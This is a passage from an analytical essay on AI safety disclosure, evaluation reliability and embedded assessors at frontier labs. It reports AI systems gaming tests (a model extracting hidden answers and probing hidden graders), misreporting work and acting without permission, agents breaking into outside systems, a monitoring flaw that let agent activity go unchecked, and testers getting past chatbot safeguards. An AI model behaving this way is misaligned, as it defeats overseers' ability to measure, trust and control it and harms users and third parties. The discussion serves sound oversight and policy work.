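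Critics reply that the dangers are already clear enough to justify more than disclosure. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, wants the government to decide whether a frontier model is safe before the public can use it, as it does for other products that affect health and safety. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes government examinations and audits by accredited verifiers. It would keep disclosure, including confidential quarterly reports on how far a company has automated its own research. ARI insists in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that private checks can never replace the government's authority to act.

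The government has intervened even without standards. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They want an expert agency that enforces rules on both safety testing and transparency. If officials are going to block models, it seems better for companies and the public to know the criteria in advance.

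Anthropic now supports more than the transparency law it proposed in 2025. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that by October 2026 the company had drafted a federal bill that would let the Commerce Department ask judges to block a model. The power would apply only to an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, from causes much like those in SB 53. That summer, Miranda Bogen of CDT had argued that the risks would remain unless interventions changed companies' incentives to test for problems and fix them. A power limited to imminent disasters would do little to change those incentives day to day, though it would be very useful in the rare case where it applied.

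Some standards need more evidence than others. To set a maximum score on a biological weapons test, a government has to know how test scores relate to real attacks, and nobody has good data on that. Much less evidence is needed to require that developers be able to shut down their own agents, or that they keep hacking tests isolated from the open internet. The Hugging Face break-in alone is a fairly strong argument for both rules. The argument for requiring disclosure before setting standards therefore works better against numerical limits than against basic precautions.

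Disclosure laws can also displace stronger rules. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many important requirements for safety and testing. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have set national rules on transparency and audits while stopping states from adding their own. In cases like these, disclosure is a compromise that settles the debate, at least for a few years, and companies that want to avoid stricter rules have good reason to support it.

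California seems to be moving the other way. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes proposals from Newsom that would let the state order a model shut down in an emergency, put independent evaluators over every major developer and cap the computing power companies use for AI that does AI research. Wiblin strongly favours the plan and would go further in places. None of the proposals is law, but the legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

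Supporters of disclosure hoped that a transparency law would be followed by stronger rules. That seems to be happening, but it is hard to give SB 53 much of the credit. The incidents that alarmed legislators became public through Hugging Face, reporters and OpenAI's announcements, some of them made under pressure. The first public summary of incidents that companies report under SB 53 isn't due until 2027, so legislators may vote on the next set of rules before it is published.

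## Whether the published results can be trusted

A law can make a company publish its test results and punish it for lying about them, but true results can still mislead. The argument for disclosure assumes that outsiders can use a published figure to judge how safe a system is and to compare it with a competitor's. This assumption fails if the test measures the wrong thing, if the figure depends heavily on a scoring choice, or if the company ran the test many times and published only the best run. It also fails if a model can recognise that it is being tested and behaves better then than in ordinary use.

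### Tests that miss the risk

Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic criticised this measure in a research paper on 13 November 2026, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well, although a suicidal person may need sympathy and directions to human support. A model that refuses every question about hacking does not help people protect their own systems. If customers judged companies on refusals alone, a company could raise its score by making its product worse. Anthropic wants developers to test for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

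Many tests also consist of a single question and answer. Anthropic gives the example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can show that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

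The length of the conversation can change the result enormously. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of messages, regardless of what came before. A single-question test would find a 2% failure rate, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 messages is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Both figures are correct. A parent would probably care more about the 33%, since teenagers rarely stop at one message.

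Results also depend on whether the tester is trying to get past the safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to about 11% of ordinary test prompts and 19% of the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks.

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because there are too many conversations for people to read. According to Kumari, Anthropic says these automated judges may accept a harmful answer because it includes a warning, and may give higher marks to models from their own company. If each developer uses its own model as the judge, their published results could differ even if their products were equally safe.

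### One model with three results

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark it.

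The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

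The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A firm that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it can't use a program that passes the tests only by cheating. A security team might care a great deal that Sol could find and exploit flaws in its test environment, though that doesn't mean Sol could do 270 hours of work without cheating. A developer could quote 270 hours to impress customers or 11 hours to reassure a regulator, and both figures would be real results from the same test.

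METR sensibly published all three figures and explained the rules. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So even an outside evaluation can rest partly on the developer's own scores.

### Publishing only the best run

Chance affects most test scores, so a company that repeats a test often enough will eventually get a flattering result. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

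If all 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that entered one model of the same quality would get no such boost and would look clearly worse.

In practice the versions differ, so some of the winner's lead is real, and choosing the best candidate is ordinary product development. But publishing the score the company used to choose it is misleading. The company could correct this by retesting the chosen version and publishing the new score, which would not benefit from the earlier luck. It could also say how many versions it tested. Neither step would reveal how it built the model.

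### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues (2024) popularised the term "safetywashing" in AI research. It means presenting something as safety progress when it doesn't make a system safer. They were concerned that companies could do this with ordinary improvements in capability. For dozens of language models, they combined scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely the results of various safety benchmarks correlated with that score. A correlation of 1 would mean that a safety benchmark ranked the models in exactly the same order as the capability score did, and 0 would mean no relationship.

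Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. The correlation was similar for a widely used test of ethical judgement and much weaker for tests of social bias. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous. A developer could therefore have raised its scores on some safety benchmarks just by training a larger model.

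Those benchmarks still have some value, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the reason. But companies are already working hard to make their models more capable. If a safety score rises with capability, publishing it gives them little reason to do anything extra. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to concentrate on safety measures that don't improve automatically with capability.

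Later work has found other reasons a score may not reflect a model's safety. Anthropic warned in its November paper that test questions can end up in a model's training data, so the model recognises them and passes. METR's experience with Sol suggests that a more capable model might also score higher because it is better at finding flaws in the test.

Published scores can mislead even when no company sets out to deceive anyone. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks over 40 monthly rounds. The models had six abilities, including coding, reasoning and safety. Compared with customers, the benchmarks gave more weight to coding and reasoning and, in later rounds, less weight to safety. Developers learned which spending raised their scores fastest, and a gap opened between the scores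 and how well the models met customers' needs.

Dave and colleagues then used their simulation to compare public benchmarks with ones that kept their questions and scoring weights private. Privacy narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private versions rewarded. They built in many of these features by hand and treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test. It seems likely that in real markets, too, keeping questions private can stop a developer from training on them but can't fix a test that rewards the wrong ability.

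### When gaming the test pays better

A company might also game a test on purpose. In the earlier invented example, the company could protect $20 million of profit either by building the safeguard or by spending an assumed $5 million a year to tune its model to the published test. Only the safeguard would also save it $10 million in expected losses from incidents.

| Response | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Gain |
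|---|---|---|---|
| Build the safeguard | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Tune the model to the test | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |

The company makes $5 million more by gaming the test. Other people lose an expected $60 million a year (2% of $3 billion) because the company hasn't reduced the chance of an incident.

An outside check can reverse this. If customers find out about the gaming with probability p, and the company then loses the $20 million it was trying to protect, its gain from gaming the test is

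15 − 20p

in millions of dollars. This is less than the $10 million from the safeguard if p is more than 25%. If exposure also costs the company $20 million in contracts with customers who no longer trust it, the threshold falls to 12.5%. Outside assessors therefore don't have to catch every case. But what matters here is the chance that customers find out, so an assessor who uncovers the gaming and can't publish it adds nothing to p.

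### What investigators found without permission

The simplest outside check is to use the product the way any customer could, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in Gender Shades. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that they randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

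All four products resisted somewhat by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to write attack plans, then used research, surveillance and expert advice to check what they safely could. GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable.

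GAO's results are good evidence that a determined person can get past the safeguards on all four products, since one success on each is enough to show this is possible. It is less clear how much the chatbots contributed to the plans. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from, and GAO referred the company to additional information on its methods. An inexperienced attacker might also have needed far more time than GAO's investigators.

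The tests can't show which product is safest. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons. If attempts to get harmful help succeed half the time on each of two chatbots, the chatbots are equally safe, but three attempts on each have a 69% chance of producing different scores. GAO also assigned scenarios at random, so a chatbot that helped with the grid may have faced an easier or harder scenario than one that helped with the bomb.

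GAO also withheld how it got past the platforms' safeguards, which keeps those methods from attackers. Its detailed findings don't name the platforms, so customers have no reason to prefer any of the four, and the pressure falls on the whole industry, mostly through Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. When the report came out on 18 November, she said one of the committee's first hearings would cover AI risks.

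### Letting assessors inside

Covert testers can only test products that customers can use. Outsiders with the developer's permission can test a model before its release, but until recently they often saw only the finished version, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester can't learn by questioning the model.

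Good results are similarly hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

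*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for placing assessors inside AI companies, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It describes the first such exercise, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The exercise showed that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which caused the monitoring to skip it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a system card could have described the monitoring accurately without revealing it.

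Assessors also need enough time and people to use their access. METR and Redwood had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and they could not query the model involved. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

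Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Assessors should be able to see anything they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. A named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response, and the company should publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. The plan would let outsiders see whether a finding led to a change.

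Companies legitimately worry that assessors may overhear trade secrets or lose confidential information. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervised access and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. They point out that under strong restrictions like these, an assessor could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

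### What became of the companies' pledges

Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to keeping its September promise to host embedded evaluators. Altman had said OpenAI's evaluators would get "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

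These terms don't extend to all of Anthropic's evaluators. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, but it has narrower access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try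 to undermine their developers' control.

METR plans to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It would choose its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones notes that OpenAI has admitted the work will cover less than METR had proposed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That could make OpenAI's models safer, but it looks more like technical help than an independent check.

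Critics focused on the restrictions on talking to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have any substantive conversation. This could easily discourage employees with the most serious concerns from speaking. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

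The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but that it hasn't done what Altman promised. Transluce's description of its own access makes the second point hard to dispute. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is much easier for a company to keep a promise of independent assessment than to give assessors the kind of access an employee has.

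It is too early to judge either programme by its results. Transluce doesn't start until early December and hopes to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in 2027.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Both companies choose their own assessors. Even an unpaid assessor may worry that publishing an embarrassing report will jeopardize their access to the next model. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who will work there, though Transluce describes this as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

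Payment makes the problem worse. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund an assessment by the consulting firm Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said much the same about auditors. Accenture may do the work well, but it has more to lose than METR if Anthropic dislikes the findings.

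Goodfire may also have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire might still sell itself to OpenAI one day.

Nonprofits can avoid some of this by raising their own money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors may also try to influence an assessor, but one with that much money from elsewhere can keep operating if a company stops cooperating.

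### Who controls what the public reads

METR disclosed in its June report on Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, and that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood informally that the review was only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

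OpenAI's new agreements are better in some respects. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was, as with redactions under SB 53.

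Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This is a serious gap, because internal models carried out the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can put pressure on managers, but customers and journalists will never see the results about internal models.

The right to block findings can undo much of the benefit of a good assessor. In the invented example, the company stops gaming the test if customers have more than a 25% chance of finding out. Suppose an assessor detects gaming half the time, but the company can keep 60% of those findings out of the published report. The chance that customers find out is

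0.5 × 0.4 = 20%,

so gaming the test is still more profitable than building the safeguard.

Delaying publication is easier to defend, because publishing a security flaw before the company has repaired it could help attackers. In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The company should still have to let the assessor publish on an agreed date, even if the repair is unfinished. Otherwise it could postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

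### Why stricter terms may bring in fewer companies

Assessment terms that put more public pressure on a company also give it more reason to refuse. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may uncover misconduct and that courts may force assessors to hand over their records. If assessment is voluntary, careful companies take on these legal and reputational risks while companies that refuse avoid them. As a result, fewer companies could take part, or those that do could offer less access.

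Confidentiality agreements can make companies more willing to be assessed, as can a right to withdraw before publication, an option Charnock and colleagues mention. A private assessment may still lead a company to fix problems, as AISI's work with developers does. But if companies can withdraw whenever the findings look bad, the published reports will mostly come from companies with good findings.

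A company could also announce that outsiders had assessed it and publish nothing else. Customers might take this as a sign of safety, although a company with terrible results could make the same announcement. The company may then face less public pressure than if it had never been assessed.

Partial openness can work better. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about this, but METR has less reason than the companies to hide bad news.

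A legal duty to undergo assessment would stop companies from gaining an advantage by refusing it. Illinois will impose such a duty from 2028 by requiring audits of compliance with its own law. Until then, a developer that dislikes an assessor's terms can choose another assessor or none.

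## When accurate information fails to change what companies do

A developer may carry on as before even when it has published its results in full, independent assessors have confirmed them, and nobody has gamed the tests. The people it endangers may have no way to pressure it, or it may describe a danger openly and decide to accept it.

### When the people at risk aren't customers

In the invented example, the company left out its $20 million safeguard when only 2% of customers read the results. It would have gained only $18 million a year from the safeguard ($10 million in avoided losses and $8 million in profit from customers).

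Now raise the harm that an incident would do to other people from $3 billion to $30 billion. The safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an incident by two percentage points, so its expected benefit to everyone becomes

0.02 × ($0.5 billion + $30 billion) = $610 million a year,

but it is still worth only $18 million to the company, which still doesn't build it. Economists call harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer an externality, because the product's price leaves it out. Accurate test results can show everyone how large an externality is without making the company pay for it.

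This calculation is a little too pessimistic, because customers may care about strangers, and a larger danger would probably lead more of them to read the results. If readership rose from 2% to 3%, the company would lose $12 million from customers leaving, and the safeguard would be worth building. But customers can't take away more profit than they bring in. In the example, half of readers understand the results and 40% of those switch, so the company would lose only $400 million even if every customer read them. Customers therefore couldn't force the company to build a safeguard that cost $500 million a year, even though it would be worthwhile for society.

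People who aren't customers can also vote, sue or protest, but these work less well across borders. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the patients whose data was at risk had no vote in California. Their government could refuse to buy OpenAI's products, but the effect on the company would depend on how much the Australian market matters to it.

### When readers can't use what they read

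Even customers who are at risk may not respond. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examined laws that require lenders, doctors, shops and many others to give people information before a decision. They found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They accept that people face unfamiliar choices when dealing with experienced firms, but conclude from other researchers' studies that this kind of law "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". One of their examples, from an Illinois lending law, explains a finance charge in a sentence of about 70 words.

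Their deeper objection is that lawmakers, companies and readers all have to do a long series of difficult things correctly. If ten things must go right, and each has an independent 90% chance, the whole process works only 35% of the time.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach, because disclosure very often seems to work. The water utilities described earlier are an example. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also criticise something narrower than their title suggests, the standard information that a law makes a company give to somebody facing a choice, and they don't claim that information never helps. Their argument therefore applies well to a safety notice in a chatbot, which most people would probably click past, but much less well to a report for regulators or a bank's security team.

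A few expert readers can be enough. The company in the example needs only $10 million a year of outside pressure to add the safeguard, so one customer that brings in more than that, and would certainly leave without the safeguard, could persuade the company to build it. Everyone else would then benefit without reading the disclosures.

A large buyer might ask for stricter monitoring of its own agents and leave other customers with the old version. It also reads the results with its own risks in mind. A bank's experts would worry about a model that leaks the bank's data, but they might see a model's skill at breaking into other companies' systems as somebody else's problem. Threatening to switch suppliers also won't work if every alternative has the same fault. For example, the GAO investigators got usable information about attacks from all four chatbots they tested.

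*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues more generally that seeing an algorithmic system doesn't give anyone the power to govern it. Exposure works through shame or punishment, so the exposed company must be vulnerable to one of them. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because a piece of data is so hard to trace once it has entered their market. Ananny and Crawford also warn that exposure can make people more cynical if nothing changes afterwards. The tenth report of an escaped AI agent might then produce less pressure than the first, although no one seems to have measured this for AI.

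### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company may also understand a danger, disclose it and go ahead anyway. Anthropic's original 2023 framework restricted this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this promise with much more limited ones.

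Anthropic (2026) publicly explained its reasons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are out before the studies finish. Government action had been slow. And some protections, such as stopping the most capable states from stealing a model, may be impossible for one company to achieve.

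The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't match their precautions. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, it must explain in a published risk report how this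 affected its decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

So the new policy lets Anthropic continue in some cases where the old one required it to stop, as long as it explains itself. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but leaves the choice to Anthropic.

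The public pledge affected conduct while it was not too hard to keep. Anthropic credits it with the filters for chemical and biological weapons content that it activated in May 2025, and other companies adopted similar frameworks. The public goals that partly replaced the pledge have also had some effect. By April, Anthropic had completed an internal report on improving its safeguards and launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised, although launching such projects is much easier than succeeding at them.

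Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would achieve little because competitors would continue. If so, every developer can use the same argument to justify going ahead. Five developers could each make this argument in an honest report, and all five would continue. Better information about the danger wouldn't solve this, because they already know about it.

### The release of one Astra and the shelving of another

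In OpenAI's case, disclosure accompanied real precautions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the day before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

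OpenAI announced the slowdown together with the warning, so public reaction to the warning can't explain it. The company's own framework required the slowdown. But that framework was public, so outsiders would have had a good chance of noticing if OpenAI had ignored it, and ignoring it could have been illegal under SB 53. The case is decent evidence that a published commitment can affect a release, but it doesn't show that disclosing a danger can stop one.

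The decision to release Astra is defensible. A model that finds unknown security flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers exploit them, and restricting the most dangerous features kept some of that benefit. But OpenAI decided how much risk was acceptable for everyone whose systems Astra might attack. A hospital that had never bought anything from OpenAI could read about the risk and improve its defences, but it had no say in the release.

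By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also continued with tasks without asking permission and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. It had improved at finishing difficult tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

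Outsiders hadn't seen these results when OpenAI made its decision, so they can't have pushed for it. Managers may still have considered how the results would look in a system card, particularly after that summer's incidents.

The two models also endangered different people. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms the customer using it, whereas Astra's hacking ability mainly threatens strangers. The decisions therefore fit the idea that companies respond more to harm to their own customers. But the decisions could equally differ because OpenAI could reduce the hacking risk by restricting access, which would not make a model report its work honestly. Shelving one version was also only a delay. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

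### Whether disclosure speeds up the race

Disclosure could also make companies less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build a transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its speed is its capability minus s. The fastest team wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

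Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader keeps its lead only if the second team is no better off overtaking:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

When e is 1 and the lead is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance is 90%. News that a competitor is close behind could therefore be very dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that in general the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

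The model leaves out customers, regulators and courts, so it can't show the benefits of disclosure. AI companies also learn a lot about each other without a disclosure law, since they can use each other's products and nearly all advertise their capability scores. A law requiring them to publish risk results for released models would probably add little to the race. The danger seems greater for unreleased models, because a rival might not know how capable they are. A developer could report risk results for those models to a regulator in private.

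Disclosing safeguards could have the opposite effect, because a company can much more easily promise to be as careful as its competitors when it can see whether they are being careful. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend partly on evidence about competitors' precautions, and it hopes companies will invest in demonstrations that others can understand.

### Whether candid companies get more criticism

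Companies may learn to say less if openness mainly gives critics something to quote. Anthropic explained its February change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in detail and drew much criticism. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. A company that had never promised to pause would not have faced this accusation. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had expected some people to be upset, and pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described it to him as an explicit commitment.

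But people were objecting to what Anthropic did, and might have objected more if it had dropped the pledge quietly and somebody had noticed. No study appears to compare how much criticism candid and silent companies receive for similar conduct, and the cases described earlier offer mixed evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own publications, while the graders of the AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first and failed DeepSeek, which publishes much less about safety.

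If companies are in fact penalised for candour, requiring all of them to report the same facts would reduce the penalty, because journalists could then compare them on those facts. A company that volunteered more than the law requires would still face that penalty.

### Risk reports or safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that companies should publish risk reports instead. These would collect the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, departures from company policy, interviews with staff, and risks nobody has enough evidence to rule out. A risk report wouldn't have to conclude that the system was safe, or even state how risky it was.

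Redwood doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases for the risks it worries about most. A researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't, and managers will want the argument to make the company look good. The company would probably go ahead even if its researchers couldn't make a good case. Redwood also considers companies' safety policies extremely weak and vague, so checking whether a company has followed its own policy isn't enough.

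The main objection is that this is too lenient on developers. They create the risk, so they should have to show that going ahead is safe. They can also avoid collecting evidence that would count against them. A company might then report no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue, even though the company can't show that continuing is safe.

Redwood agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, and wants them to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. But it expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and doubts that criticism of a bad safety case would be enough to trigger strong action. It suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

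Each side seems to be right about a different situation. A safety case is likely to become advertising if nobody can stop the company, and outsiders then learn more from a frank list of problems. If a regulator can refuse permission, the company has to persuade the regulator, which can treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse.

Anthropic's published risk reports partly test Redwood's idea. Anthropic's policy commits the company to being candid, investigating the case for risk, and explaining any changes in its precautions. But Anthropic's own staff write the reports and its executives approve them, whereas Redwood would ideally give the work to outsiders with no financial ties to the company. The policy requires outside review only if a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for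 a review.

Redwood admits that a company might share less evidence internally if it feared that outside authors would publish it. Redwood is also sympathetic to delaying the full version until AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster, with trials well before then. METR has estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but there seems to be little reason to wait.

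### What liability, insurance, standards and licensing would add

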